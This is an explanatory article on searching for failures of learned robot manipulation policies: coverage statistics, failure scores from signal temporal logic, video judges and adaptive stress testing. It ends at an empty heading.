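# Searching for robot policy failures, and what the results prove

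## What evenly spread tests of a robot policy can miss

A robot policy is the program that turns what a robot senses into what it does next. In manipulation, which means grasping and moving objects, many engineers now train a neural network to imitate recordings of people steering a robot through a task, instead of writing the policy by hand. Inspecting the trained network doesn't show where it will fail, so testers have to run it and watch.

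Testers can use uniform coverage, spreading trials evenly over the conditions the robot may meet, whatever the results so far. Or they can run a failure search, in which an algorithm uses earlier results to pick conditions where the policy will probably fail. Control engineers call this falsification. The argument for searching is largely that evenly spread trials can miss failures.

### An arm, a ball and a basket

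*From 12 to 200 Demonstrations* (Cowling, 2026) describes a robot arm built from a few hundred dollars of parts. The arm has 30 seconds to put a green felt ball into a basket on a table that also holds two red felt balls. One camera faces the table and another is mounted on the gripper. One complete attempt, on hardware or in simulation, is called a rollout, and Cowling scored 1,340 rollouts over 17 days.

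Two of the four policies Cowling compared, SmolVLA and π0.5, are vision-language-action (VLA) models. Developers make a VLA model by further training a large network, which already handles web images and text, to output robot actions. The usual inputs are camera images, a written instruction and the robot's joint state, and the usual output is a "chunk" of several future actions (Kadam and Parsa, *Vision-Language-Action Models*, 2026). Cowling's π0.5 produces 50 actions at a time, about 1.6 seconds of movement, before processing new observations. The definition in *Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotics* (2025) excludes systems in which a language model only chooses among ready-made skills. For a tester, the instruction is another possible source of failure, along with the lighting and the ball.

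In a workshop version of the task, a stronger arm has to put whatever part comes along into the basket. The owner must declare the arm's operating conditions, which are the scenes, objects, instructions and disturbances in which it should work. Kim (2026), in *ROBOGATE*, a paper on a testing tool from the company AgentAI, gives a usable list for pick-and-place: a friction coefficient from 0.05 to 1.2, a mass from 50 grams to 2 kilograms, a size from 2 to 12 centimetres, the centre-of-mass offset, joint position errors of up to 0.04 radians, zero to five obstacles, four object shapes, and a set of placements on the table. *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) adds the camera viewpoint, the wording of the instruction and the table height.

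The operating conditions cover what may happen. How often each condition happens in use is a separate matter, the exposure distribution. In the workshop, perhaps most parts are dry steel and one in a thousand arrives oily. Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, attach a probability to every disturbance for the same purpose, and note that testers can get these probabilities from expert judgement or from data. ("Black-box" means testing a system through its behaviour, without reasoning about its insides.)

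### Ways to spread the trials

In practice, tests are often spread coarsely. *Video-Action Models for Data-Efficient Industrial Manipulation* (2026) tests each task under five or six fixed variations, such as different positions and orientations of the object, with three or four rollouts per variation (18 or 20 per task).

A finer plan is a grid, in which testers cut the range of every factor into bins and run a rollout for each combination of bins. When the grid gets too big, they instead scatter points to leave few gaps. Latin hypercube sampling, which Kim uses, cuts each factor's range into as many slices as there are rollouts and places the points so that every slice of every factor gets exactly one. With 200 rollouts, the arm is tested with 200 different masses, from light to heavy, and 200 different frictions, paired at random.

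Corso and colleagues describe two measures of how well test points fill the space of conditions. Dispersion is the radius of the largest ball in that space that contains no test point. Star discrepancy is the largest difference between a region's share of the points and its share of the volume. Neither measure depends on the policy, so a test plan can score well on both before any test is run.

### An even spread is not a sample of real use

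Whether tests are evenly spread depends on the scale. Kim spreads friction evenly on a logarithmic scale, which puts half of the rollouts below about 0.24. An even spread over the same range on a linear scale would put about a sixth of them there. A policy that drops every part with friction below 0.24 and no others would therefore fail about three times as often under Kim's plan.

Neither plan matches how often each condition occurs in the workshop. If only one part in a thousand is oily, both plans overstate the failure rate. Spreading tests evenly can also understate it. If six parts in ten arrive near the edge of the table but the test plan puts only one in ten there, a policy that fumbles one edge pick in ten and nothing else will fail in about 1% of the tests and 6% of the picks at work.

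Kim's results show how much the choice of tests alone can change a success rate. On a simulated Franka arm, a hand-written controller with no learned components succeeded in 33.3% of 10,000 rollouts spread over the full ranges, and in 63.9% of another 10,000 concentrated in part of them. Neither figure predicts the success rate in a particular factory. To estimate that, testers need to draw conditions at random from the exposure distribution, so they must know that distribution or have a sample of real use to draw from.

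### The odds of missing a rare failure

Random draws from real use give an unbiased average, but most of them land on ordinary scenes. Call a connected set of conditions in which the policy fails more often than is acceptable a failure region, and let p be the probability that one random draw falls inside it. Each draw misses the region with probability 1 − p. If the draws are independent, the chance that n of them all miss is

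(1 − p)^n

A set of 200 rollouts misses a region that makes up 1% of real use about 13% of the time, and a region that makes up 0.1% about 82% of the time.

| Share of real use inside the failure region | 20 rollouts all miss | 200 rollouts all miss | 2,000 rollouts all miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 1% | 82% | 13% | under 0.1% |
| 0.1% | 98% | 82% | 14% |
| 0.01% | 99.8% | 98% | 82% |

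An arm that makes a thousand picks a day would meet the 0.1% region about once a day. For a 95% chance of meeting it even once in testing, the tester needs 2,995 rollouts. Cowling allowed up to 30 seconds for each rollout and 20 more for the operator to put the balls back, and at that pace 2,995 rollouts take about 42 hours without a break. (Solved for p, the same formula gives an upper bound on the failure rate after n clean rollouts.)

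The formula holds only for independent random draws, not for a fixed list of test conditions. If testers run the same five orientations of a part four times each, they cannot find a failure at a sixth orientation, no matter how many times they repeat those five.

### Bins multiply

A full grid covers every bin and is reasonable for two or three factors, but with eight factors and ten bins each it has 100 million cells. Kim ran 30,000 simulated rollouts in just under 14 hours on one workstation; at that speed, one rollout per cell would take about five years. Kim's actual space is smaller because some factors take only a few values, but five continuous factors in ten bins each, six obstacle counts and four shapes already make 2.4 million combinations, even without varying the placement. Hardware tests cover even less. *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies*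 draws on more than 700 real rollouts per task, which is a lot of robot time, but 700 rollouts would fill only seven in every million cells of the 100-million-cell grid.

Kim computed the success rate bin by bin for one factor at a time, rather than trying to fill the grid. This is a sound way to learn that heavy or slippery objects are hard for the policy, but it works less well for failures that require a combination of factors. Kim's own results suggest such a combination, with failures rising most steeply where friction was below 0.3 and mass was half a kilogram or more.

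Suppose the workshop arm fails only when a part is in both the heaviest tenth and the slipperiest tenth of the range. That region fills 1% of the space, so 200 random points miss it 13% of the time. Latin hypercube sampling, which spreads points evenly along each factor, still misses it about 11% of the time. If failure also requires a centre of mass in the most lopsided tenth, the region shrinks to 0.1% of the space, and 200 points miss it about four times in five. There is some reason to expect such regions in learned policies, since Kadam and Parsa review evidence that some VLA models with near-perfect benchmark scores fail after small changes to the scene.

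Evenly spread tests can also miss factors that nobody listed. Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues (2024), in *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science*, tested a shirt-folding policy from a handful of fixed starting scenes, with five rollouts for each. On four of the scenes, it succeeded in 13 of 20 rollouts. After the lab was reorganised, it succeeded in none of eight rollouts from the same four scenes. They suspected that conditions had shifted, though the starting scenes matched. Neither more rollouts spread over the declared factors nor a failure search over those factors would have exposed the weakness beforehand.

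### The same scene can pass and fail

The arithmetic so far assumes that every rollout inside the failure region fails, but a learned policy can fail on one run and succeed on another from the same scene. *A Taxonomy for Evaluating Generalist Robot Manipulation Policies* (2025) defines a policy as outputting a distribution over actions, and many VLA models sample from it by refining random noise into a movement.

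Cowling measured the effect on the real arm with twelve pairs of runs. In each pair, the same trained policy ran twice on the same ten placements of the balls. The outcome changed between runs on 40 of the 120 placements. If placement had no effect and each rollout succeeded independently at its pair's average rate, the expected number of changes would be 44. A single pass is therefore weak evidence of whether a policy has mastered a placement. Placement did seem to matter a little, since policies succeeded somewhat more often on the second run where they had succeeded on the first than where they had failed.

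Some of that variation could come from the lighting or from how the balls were placed by hand. Simulation removes those causes. *Beyond Visual Quality* (Yuan, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) tested a policy that predicts future images along with its actions on 24 simulated tasks with 30 fixed scenes each, changing only the policy's random seed between runs. The policy succeeded in 64.3% of the scenes with one run per scene, and at least once in 77.4% of them with 16 runs, so more than a third of the scenes that failed on the first run succeeded on a later one. *Understanding the Impact of Geometric Foundation Models on Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) ran the same simulated experiment ten times with NVIDIA's GR00T N1.5, at ten trials per scene, and reported success rates from 12% to 28%.

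It makes more sense, then, to give each condition x a failure probability q(x) than to mark it pass or fail. The failure rate in use is the average of q(x) over the exposure distribution:

P_fail = E[q(x)], with x drawn from real use

A miss is more likely when the policy fails only some of the time in a failure region. Suppose the region makes up 1% of real use and the policy fails in half of its rollouts there. A random rollout then shows the failure with probability 0.5%, and 200 of them all succeed 37% of the time, compared with 13% if the policy always failed in the region. If the tester instead draws 40 scenes and runs each five times, the chance of seeing no failure rises to 68%, because most of the repeats go to scenes outside the region. New scenes are always at least as good as repeats for finding a failure, but the tester can estimate q(x) for a particular scene only by repeating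 it, so the two goals have to share the same budget of rollouts.

### Three different jobs

Corso and colleagues distinguish three tasks that are easily confused because all of them are called "testing". A method that works well for one may work poorly for another.

Falsification looks for any disturbance that makes the system violate its specification. For the workshop arm, that could be a two-kilogram oily sphere at the far edge of the table with five obstacles around it. The search needs no exposure distribution, and it may return a case that will never occur in the workshop.

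Most-likely failure analysis looks for the failing case with the highest probability in use. For example, it might find that the policy fails on a slightly dim afternoon when a part lies a few centimetres from its usual spot. The tester needs a model of exposure, meaning how often each condition occurs in use, and the result is only as accurate as that model. The probability of the most likely failure also isn't the failure rate, because that failure can be rare even when the many less likely ones are common in total.

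The last task is to estimate P_fail itself. Random draws from real use do this directly, but when failures are rare they require the amount of testing shown in the table above. Corso and colleagues define all three tasks for a system in which the disturbances alone determine the outcome. A policy that draws its own random noise fits this definition if the tester counts its random seed as one of the disturbances.

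Any failure can be evidence that the policy has a fault within its operating conditions, and the most likely failure can also be evidence for what to repair first. Only an estimate of P_fail can support a claim about how often the robot will fail at work. A safety argument, which is a structured case linking claims about safety to their evidence, usually needs such a claim.

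## Defining the conditions, the valid tests and the failure score

Before an algorithm can search for failures of the workshop arm, the tester has to decide which conditions it may change, which of the resulting scenes are fair tests, and which score it should minimize. Mistakes in these choices do more damage in a search than in an evenly spread test. If a badly defined scene gets a low score, the search tries many more like it, whereas the same scene among 200 random ones would spoil only one result.

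### What the search may change

In *Red-Teaming of Vision-Language-Action Models via Quality Diversity Environment Generation*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) vary 25 numbers to search for simulated scenes that make a VLA model fail. The numbers set the positions of the objects, the position and angle of the camera, the position of the light, and the colours of the background and reflections. An algorithm can change any of these slightly and compare the results, as it can with friction, mass and size. The wording of an instruction has no numeric scale, so to include it the tester has to supply a list of phrasings or a language model that writes them.

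The robot's own mechanics belong on the list too, because an arm never executes exactly the motion that the policy commands. In *Taming VLAs Under Robot Execution Errors*, Lee, Baek and colleagues (2026) simulate four causes of this mismatch at each joint: friction, backlash (play between the gears when a joint reverses), compliance (flexing under load) and errors in compensating for gravity. Each cause has a severity factor that a search can vary, with 1 as the nominal strength. They tested π0.5 on LIBERO, a standard set of simulated tabletop tasks. Its success rate was 97.0% without execution errors and averaged 49.1% over seven scenarios, which included a heavy payload, worn gears and joints that warm up. With wear in every joint, it fell to 29.5%.

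Where they can, testers should take the ranges from measurements. Lee and colleagues replayed a pick-and-place movement three times on a real arm carrying a bowl with 1 kg of weights, then adjusted their payload scenario until the simulated arm strayed from its path by similar amounts. The adjusted model matched the real deviations more closely than the usual shortcut of adding random noise to the commands. They also found an average mismatch between commanded and executed motion of 32.9% on a new arm and 35.0% on one that had been in use for a year, so testers shouldn't treat even a new arm as error-free.

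The width of the ranges largely decides what a search can find. Zhao and colleagues drew scenes evenly from the full valid range of all 25 numbers, with four rollouts per scene and 800 scenes for each of three VLA models. They counted the scenes in which a model both succeeded and failed, and on average found none for the first model, 29 for the second and 179 for the third. In most of the other scenes, the models failed consistently. A search over ranges this wide finds failures immediately, so it has nothing to narrow down. If the workshop really contains all those conditions, the owner needs to know how common failures are, and a tester who shrinks the ranges to get a more interesting search should say so in the results.

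To find the most likely failure or estimate a failure rate, the tester also needs the probability of each combination of conditions. Gear wear raises both friction and backlash, so Lee and colleagues raise both in their worn-gear scenario. If 1 in 20 arms has worn gears, a tester might give high friction and high backlash a probability of 1 in 20 each. Multiplying these as if they were independent would put the probability of a worn arm at 1 in 400.

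### Scenes in which no controller could succeed

Failure on the two-kilogram oily sphere at the far edge of the table, the earlier example of what falsification might return, may not be the policy's fault. Two fingers that each press with force N on the sides of a part can hold a weight of at most 2μN, where μ is the friction coefficient. At μ = 0.05, holding two kilograms takes 196 N from each finger. If the owner has set a limit of 60 N per finger, the arm can pinch at most 0.6 kg of such a slippery part with any controller.

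A dropped sphere in that scene is evidence about the gripper or the conditions the owner declared, not about how well the policy learned. The remedy is to change the gripper or the conditions. But if the arm crushes the sphere or sweeps an obstacle off the table while trying, that still counts against the policy, because a policy can always leave a part where it is. Testers should therefore exclude unsolvable scenes from tests of completion but keep them in tests of harm.

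For pinching, the rule is that the mass in kilograms must be at most 12.2 times the friction coefficient, and the tester can give this to the search as a constraint. Most scenes have no such formula, so the tester can instead have another controller try the scene, such as one that reads exact object positions from the simulator, or have a person steer the arm. One success proves that the scene is solvable, but a failure is weak evidence that it isn't. Kim's hand-written controller succeeded in only a third of its rollouts over the full ranges, so using it as the reference would leave most scenes undecided.

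Zhao and colleagues use the policy itself to judge whether a scene is solvable. If all four rollouts in a scene fail, they set its failure rate to zero, so the search gains nothing by choosing that scene. This suits their purpose, since they later train the policy on its own successes and need at least one per scene. In a safety test, the same rule would discard the worst faults. A policy that fails 95% of the time in a solvable scene will fail all four rollouts about 81% of the time, and the search will then treat the scene as harmless.

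### Scenes that no longer match the instruction

Suppose the instruction is "pick up the bowl next to the plate" and the search has moved the bowl to the other end of the table. No bowl is next to the plate any more, and whatever the policy does next proves nothing. Zhao and colleagues repair such scenes before running them. Write θ for the list of numbers that the search proposed and θ′ for the repaired list. The repair solves

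minimize ‖θ′ − θ‖², subject to θ′ meeting the conditions that the instruction implies

which means that it makes the smallest change that restores the meaning. Take a bowl and a plate 30 cm apart along one edge of the table, and let "next to" mean at most 15 cm. Moving the bowl alone by 15 cm costs 15² = 225. Moving each of them by 7.5 cm costs 2 × 7.5² = 112.5, so the repair moves both. Some conditions are either-or: two objects that must not overlap can sit left and right of each other, or the other way round. The solver handles these with variables that can only be 0 or 1, which makes the problem a mixed-integer quadratic program. Zhao and colleagues also subtract the size of the repair from the search's reward, to steer it away from invalid proposals. Changes that cannot alter the meaning, such as a new background colour, need no repair.

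Repair makes the smallest possible change, so repaired scenes often end up at the limit of what the conditions allow. Here, that puts the bowl and plate exactly 15 cm apart, where people might disagree about whether they are still "next to" each other. A tester can avoid such disputes by setting a stricter condition than the loosest reading of "next to". The tester should record the numbers and probability of the repaired scene, because that is the scene the robot faced.

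When a test changes the wording instead of the scene, the instruction must keep its meaning. *MANIGUARD* (2026), a benchmark for safe manipulation, replaces verbs and prepositions in the instruction with synonyms and keeps the goal, robot, cameras and safety requirements fixed. If the result changes, the wording is the only likely cause. Prepositions need particular care because "beside the plate" can replace "next to the plate", but "on the plate" is a different task.

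### Unfinished tasks and harmful ones

People can watch the same rollout and disagree about whether it failed. Kress-Gazit and colleagues describe a robot that poured ice from a cup into a sink, hesitated, set the cup down on the table and tipped it over. Two of the three authors watching thought it had failed, and the third thought it had succeeded. They recommend writing detailed criteria in advance ("placed the cup back on the table without tipping it over") and having someone other than the author of the criteria do the scoring, since a second person will notice gaps in the wording.

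The search criteria should also distinguish unfinished tasks from harmful ones. In a pancake-flipping test by Kress-Gazit and colleagues, one policy succeeded in 11 of 17 rollouts and collided with something in two of them. Another succeeded in 4 of 23 and never collided. *SafeManip* (2026), a benchmark that tracks safety rules throughout each simulated rollout, found a similar split across seven policies. The most capable were often the least safe per opportunity, and some rollouts reached the goal by unsafe means but would still count as successes in a success rate. Success rates usually rely on a check of the final state. *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey by Wan, Yue and colleagues of about 150 ways of judging robot behaviour, points out that a run can satisfy such a check exactly and still fail the task.

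If the workshop owner uses one search for both harm and incomplete work, the more common kind of failure will dominate the results. If the policy often gives up on a part, the search will fill up with unfinished tasks and miss the rare crushed finger. It is safer to run a separate search for each kind, with its own budget.

### A score from signal temporal logic

Signal temporal logic is a formal language for requirements on quantities that change over time, such as the force on a gripper. For each rollout it gives a yes or no and also a number, which engineers call robustness. The number is positive if the rollout met the requirement and negative if it did not, and its size is the distance from the boundary. It can serve directly as the failure score. Mensah and Kress-Gazit (2026), in *SPECOLA*, set out the rules for computing it:

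- For a basic requirement that some quantity be at least zero, the score at each moment is that quantity.
- "Always" takes the smallest score over the time window.
- "Eventually" takes the largest score over the window.
- "And" takes the smaller of two scores.
- "Not" reverses the sign.

Let the workshop arm's requirement be that the force F on the part always stays within 60 N and that the height h of the part eventually reaches 5 cm. After dividing each margin by its own threshold, the score is

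min( smallest value over time of (60 − F)/60, largest value over time of (h − 5)/5 )

In a rollout with a peak force of 52 N and a greatest height of 7 cm, the force margin is 8/60 = 0.13 and the lift margin is 2/5 = 0.40. The score is the smaller margin, 0.13.

| Peak force | Greatest height | Force margin | Lift margin | Score | Lifted to 5 cm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 52 N | 7 cm | 0.13 | 0.40 | 0.13 | yes |
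| 58 N | 7 cm | 0.03 | 0.40 | 0.03 | yes |
| 66 N | 7 cm | −0.10 | 0.40 | −0.10 | yes |
| 30 N | 4 cm | 0.50 | −0.20 | −0.20 | no |

A test that only asks whether the arm lifted the part would count the 66 N rollout as a success. (The table combines harm and completion to show the arithmetic; in two separate searches each margin would be a score of its own.)

Without the division, the result would depend on the units. The raw margins in the first row are 8 N and 2 cm, so the lift margin is smaller. In millimetres the lift margin is 20, so the force margin is smaller. Kress-Gazit and colleagues show the effect on real data. They required a robot to keep its gripper above a certain height whenever it touched a bowl. Their score combined contact sensor readings, which ranged from about 20 to over 500, with a height requirement of 0.25. Rollouts without contact scored around 80 and those with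 contact around 0, so the score mostly separated those two groups, and the differences in height were visible only on a magnified scale.

Choosing to divide by the threshold means scoring a force 10% over the limit and a lift 10% short as equally bad, and the owner may not agree. The division is also impossible when the threshold is zero, as it is for the closed drawer in Mensah and Kress-Gazit's worked example. There the tester would have to divide by the drawer's range of travel instead.

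The formula also scores only what it states. A part that the arm lifts to 7 cm and then drops still earns a lift margin of 0.40, because "eventually" uses the best moment in the rollout. To rule that out, the tester must require the part to stay above 5 cm for, say, one second. "Always" uses the worst moment, so one spurious spike in the force signal can set the score for the whole rollout.

All of this requires access to the quantities in the formula. Mensah and Kress-Gazit's tool reads them from nine simulation environments. Their example requirements for the drawer task include contact forces below 140 newtons and wrist torque commands within 12 newton-metres. On hardware, sensors measure force and joint angles, but object positions have to come from cameras, which introduce their own errors.

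### Why a bare success or failure is a poor guide

Suppose the policy succeeds in 99% of scenes and the only feedback is success or failure. Until the first failure, every result is the same and gives the algorithm no basis for choosing a direction, so it finds that failure no faster than random testing would. With the score in the table, the step from 52 N to 58 N shows that the search is moving in the right direction before anything has failed.

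Because the same scene can pass and fail, testers often run each scene several times and use the share of failures. With four rollouts, that share has only five possible values. Zhao and colleagues found that this produced many ties and gave their search little guidance, and they had to add a smoother signal. The share is also noisy. In four rollouts, a scene with a true failure probability of 20% will fail at least twice about 18% of the time, and a scene with 50% will fail at most once about 31% of the time, so the milder scene can easily look worse. The scene that looks worst among hundreds has probably also failed more often than expected by chance, which makes its measured failure rate too high.

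Margins also vary between runs, and averaging them can hide a failure. Four rollouts of one scene with margins of 0.4, 0.4, 0.4 and −0.1 have a positive average of 0.275, even though one of them failed. *ROVER* (2025), a scheme in which a regulator writes the temporal-logic requirements, starts its evaluation from a table with one score per rollout and requirement. A tester who keeps that table can find the worst margin and the share of failures as well as the average.

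### When a model judges the video

When a tester has only a video, developers increasingly use a vision-language model, which reads images and text and answers in text, to judge whether the robot succeeded. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tested thirteen such judges on 2,197 manipulation attempts from fourteen public sources, twelve of them real-world. It reports balanced accuracy, the average of the shares of failures and of successes that a judge recognizes, so guessing scores 0.50. The best judge, Google's 2025 model Gemini 3 Flash, reached 0.77, though newer models may do better. Judges did well when they could tell the outcome from which object had moved. When the outcome depended on contact, they scored close to chance, and none exceeded 0.60 on an assembly task board.

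All five judges trained specially for the job scored below the general models they were built from, though two were nearly level. RoboFAC-7B's developers reported 80.6% accuracy, but this figure is misleading because 79.7% of the attempts in their test set were failures, so calling every attempt a failure would have scored almost as well. Given 30 failures and 30 successes, RoboFAC-7B identified all the failures but also labelled 28 of the successes as failures. A search that relied on this judge would report many failures that were really successes.

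Other judges make the opposite error. Navasardyan and colleagues read a sample of the reasoning written by Gemma-4-31B, the strongest open model they tested, and found that it tended to call doubtful cases successes. In one video the robot drops an apple on the way to a bowl, but the model's reasoning places the apple clearly inside the bowl. They followed no fixed protocol when reading the sample, so this is an impression rather than a measurement. The failures the model missed were mostly physical, such as jaws closing on nothing or a grasp that slips, which are the failures to expect from an arm that handles oily parts. Voting among the three strongest judges gained about two points. Cropping the video to the part of the scene that decides the outcome raised Gemini 3 Flash's score from 0.773 to 0.797, correcting 223 verdicts but making 160 correct ones wrong.

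A judge with this accuracy produces mostly false alarms when real failures are rare. Suppose it recognizes 77% of failures and 77% of successes, and the arm fails in 20 of 1,000 rollouts. The judge flags about 15 of the failures and about 225 successes, so only 6% of its alarms are real failures. A failure search can make this worse because it concentrates on whatever conditions produce alarms. If the judge misreads dim scenes, the search will return dim scenes in which the arm did nothing wrong.

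Wan and colleagues draw the same distinction for other uses of such scores. Scattered errors average out when someone uses a score to rank a fixed set of rollouts, but one rare region where the score is wrong is enough to make it unusable when an algorithm optimizes against it. In their main case, a policy trained on the score, the damage comes from false successes, because training drives the policy toward them. A failure search instead moves toward false failures, and it moves away from real failure regions when false successes make them look safe.

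For this reason the two error rates should stay separate, as Wan and colleagues recommend, and the tester should measure both on the kind of rollouts the search will produce. In one evaluation they cite, the same judge's accuracy differed by eight points between recorded and model-generated video. Checks that read exact simulator state need measuring as well. In one tool Wan and colleagues describe for attacking robot policies, the test for unsafe behaviour fired in 2 of 50 rollouts without an attack. With so few rollouts, the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.5% to 14%, so an attack that "succeeds" 10% of the time would be hard to tell from no attack.

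Someone who watches the videos of reported failures can catch the false alarms but not the hidden failures, which are among the rollouts the judge passed. Checking those rollouts at random is slow. In the example above, about 5 of some 760 passes are real failures, so a person who reviews 100 passes will most likely see none. It takes less work to test the judge before the search starts, using rollouts whose outcomes the tester already knows, including many slips and near-misses.

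## Adaptive stress testing: finding the most likely path to a failure

So far, the tester has fixed every condition before the rollout starts. But disturbances can also occur while the workshop arm is working, such as someone bumping the table or the part shifting on an oily surface. A bump that does no harm while the arm is reaching can make it drop the part if it comes as the fingers close. Adaptive stress testing (AST) searches sequences of such disturbances for the most probable one that ends in a failure.

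### A second agent picks the disturbances

Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, set out the method and tried it on an aircraft collision-avoidance system. It needs a simulator containing the system under test, a definition of failure, and a disturbance model, which gives the probability density p(x | s) of each disturbance x when the simulator is in state s. A second agent then works against the system under test. At every time step:

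1. The agent chooses a disturbance, such as a 2 mm nudge to the part.
2. The simulator applies it, the policy reacts, and time moves on by one step.
3. The simulator returns the density of that disturbance, whether a failure has occurred, and how close the run came to one.
4. The agent receives a reward that depends on these three outputs.

This makes the search a Markov decision process, in which an agent acts step by step to maximize its total reward, and each new state depends only on the current state and action. Reinforcement learning solves such problems by trial and error. Here, the disturbances are the actions, and the robot policy is part of the environment.

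The reward is

- R_E, a constant of zero or more, if the run ends in a failure
- −d if the run ends without a failure, where d is the miss distance
- log p(x | s) at every step before the end

The sum of the log densities is the logarithm of their product, so among runs that fail, the one with the largest total reward has the highest density. The agent uses the miss distance to compare how close two harmless runs came to a failure. For two aircraft, this is the distance between them at their closest point. For the workshop arm, the tester can use the failure score from signal temporal logic.

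### Ten nudges or one jolt

Suppose a nearby machine shakes the table, moving the part sideways at every time step by a normally distributed distance with a standard deviation of 1 mm. Cowling's π0.5 moves for 1.6 seconds between observations and cannot react to the part's movement during that time. We can divide this interval into ten steps. The log-density of a disturbance z standard deviations from the mean is a constant minus z²/2.

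In one failing run, the part moves 1 mm in the same direction at each of the ten steps, and the fingers close beside it. In another, it lies still for nine steps and then jumps 4 mm as the fingers touch it, which tips it over.

| Failing run | Cost in log-density |
|---|---|
| Ten nudges of 1 standard deviation | 10 × 1²/2 = 5 |
| One jolt of 4 standard deviations | 4²/2 = 8 |

The ten nudges have a penalty 3 lower than the jolt's, so their probability density is about 20 times higher (e³ ≈ 20). A single jolt that moved the part the same 10 mm as the nudges would have a penalty of 50. When disturbances add up, the most likely path to a failure spreads them evenly, and a tester who tries only big shoves would miss it. AST would report the drift, and the developer could then make the policy look at the table more often.

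The constant cancels here because both runs last ten steps, but it doesn't cancel between runs of different lengths. With distances in millimetres the constant is −0.92 per step, so a run that fails after four steps gains 5.5 over one that fails after ten, merely by being shorter. In centimetres the constant is +1.38, and longer runs gain instead. The tester can avoid this by dividing each density by its highest value, so that a step without a disturbance contributes zero in any unit.

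### Setting the penalty for runs that don't fail

The penalty for a run that ends without a failure has to be larger than the penalty for the disturbances that cause one. Suppose the undisturbed arm finishes with a failure score of 0.40. If the tester uses that score directly as d, the undisturbed run gets a penalty of 0.40 and the drift gets a penalty of 5. The agent then gets the highest reward by leaving the part alone, and the search finds no failure.

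*Adaptive Failure Search Using Critical States from Domain Experts* (2023) describes a reward with a constant penalty for every run without a failure, plus an optional term that ranks such runs. If the constant is 100 and the optional term is 100 times the failure score, the total penalty is 140 for the undisturbed run and still 5 for the drift, which ends in a failure. A run that ends with a score of 0.03 has a penalty of 103 plus the penalty for its disturbances, so the agent's reward still improves as it gets closer to a failure.

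No such ranking is available for some failures. For example, a policy may pick up the wrong part with no measurable sign beforehand. Koren and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Adaptive Stress Testing without Domain Heuristics using Go-Explore*, warn that without such a sign, rewarding likely disturbances can steer the agent away from failures. They replaced the usual learner with go-explore, an algorithm for problems in which rewards give little guidance. In a simulated scenario with a car and a pedestrian crossing the road, go-explore found failures without using a distance signal, while other reinforcement learning methods could not.

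The standard reward also treats all failures alike. If the limit is 60 N, squeezing a part with 61 N counts the same as crushing it with 200 N, and the agent will return whichever is more likely. *Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems* (2020) makes the reward depend on severity as well as likelihood. A workshop owner who cares mainly about crushed fingers would need a similar reward or a stricter definition of failure.

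### Tree search and deep reinforcement learning

Monte Carlo tree search builds a tree of disturbance sequences, starting from the beginning of the run. At each point it has already visited, it follows the branch with the largest value of

Q + c √(ln N / n)

Q is the average total reward after taking this branch, and N and n are the numbers of visits to the point and the branch. The second term favours branches that the search has rarely tried. When the search reaches a new point, it finishes the run with random disturbances and uses the total reward to update Q along the path. A separate rule limits how quickly new branches appear. With Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues' settings, a point with 100 visits has about 25 branches, so the search revisits old branches often enough to estimate their average rewards.

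The program under test was compiled, and its internal state could not be read. The tree search therefore chooses random seeds, the numbers that start a random number generator, instead of choosing disturbances directly. The same list of seeds always produces the same run, so the search can return to any earlier point by replaying the seeds up to that point, and an engineer can replay a failure exactly.

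This works for a robot policy only if the seeds also control the policy's own random noise. It is also better to leave the density of that noise out of the reward. If a VLA model turns 350 random numbers into a chunk of 50 movements with seven values each, the log-density of those numbers has a standard deviation of about 13 across chunks, which is much larger than the difference of 3 between the nudges and the jolt. Rerunning each failing sequence of disturbances with fresh noise then shows how often it still fails.

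Deep reinforcement learning trains a neural network to output a disturbance at each step. The network can learn that a 3.9 mm push acts much like a 4 mm one, which a search over seeds can't do because neighbouring seeds produce unrelated disturbances. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) reports that deep reinforcement learning found more likely failures than tree search, and found them more efficiently. The method suits long runs with many continuous disturbances, if the tester can set the disturbances directly and has enough compute for training. Tree search is simpler for a closed simulator that lets the tester do little more than reset it, step it and set its seed.

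Both need many runs. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues used 2,000 iterations for each two-aircraft encounter. At the speed of Kim's robot simulations, 2,000 rollouts take nearly an hour, and repeating the search from 100 starting scenes takes about four days. Large VLA models may be slower. Where rollouts are that slow, a search guided by a surrogate model, a fast statistical model that predicts the results of untried rollouts, may be the better choice.

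### The aircraft collision-avoidance study

An aircraft collision-avoidance system watches nearby traffic and tells the pilot to climb, descend or hold a vertical speed. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues tested prototypes of ACAS X, which the US Federal Aviation Administration was developing to replace TCAS. They defined a failure as two aircraft coming within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

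An existing statistical model of US radar data supplied the starting positions for two-aircraft encounters and the pilots' random commands. Simulated pilots obeyed the first instruction after five seconds and later ones after three. The search could change only what the pilots did when they were not following an instruction. It found a near-collision in 18 of 100 two-aircraft encounters and 25 of 100 three-aircraft encounters.

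For comparison, they ran random simulation for the same computing time on the same laptop, so the tree search's time included its overhead. The tree search found more near-collisions when given more time, while random simulation found none at any time limit they tried.

Many of the near-collisions had several causes. In one, the system told a pilot to climb, but the two aircraft crossed in altitude during the five-second delay, so the pilot began the climb from below the other aircraft. With three aircraft, the search found cases in which all three received conflicting messages and the system told them all to hold the same climb rate. The developers already knew of this fault, so finding it was also a check on the search.

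They then ran two simulators side by side, one with each system, and rewarded the agent when one system failed and the other did not.

| Search over 2,700 starting encounters | Failing paths | Starting encounters they came from |
|---|---|---|
| ACAS X fails, TCAS does not | 28 | 10 |
| TCAS fails, ACAS X does not | 39 | 22 |

In large random simulations, ACAS X also had a lower rate of near-collisions, by 17% to 54% depending on the set of encounters. The search ranked the two systems the same way, but its counts don't measure how much safer ACAS X is. A developer who has retrained the workshop policy could use the same arrangement to find disturbances that break the new version but didn't break the old one.

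### Uses on robots

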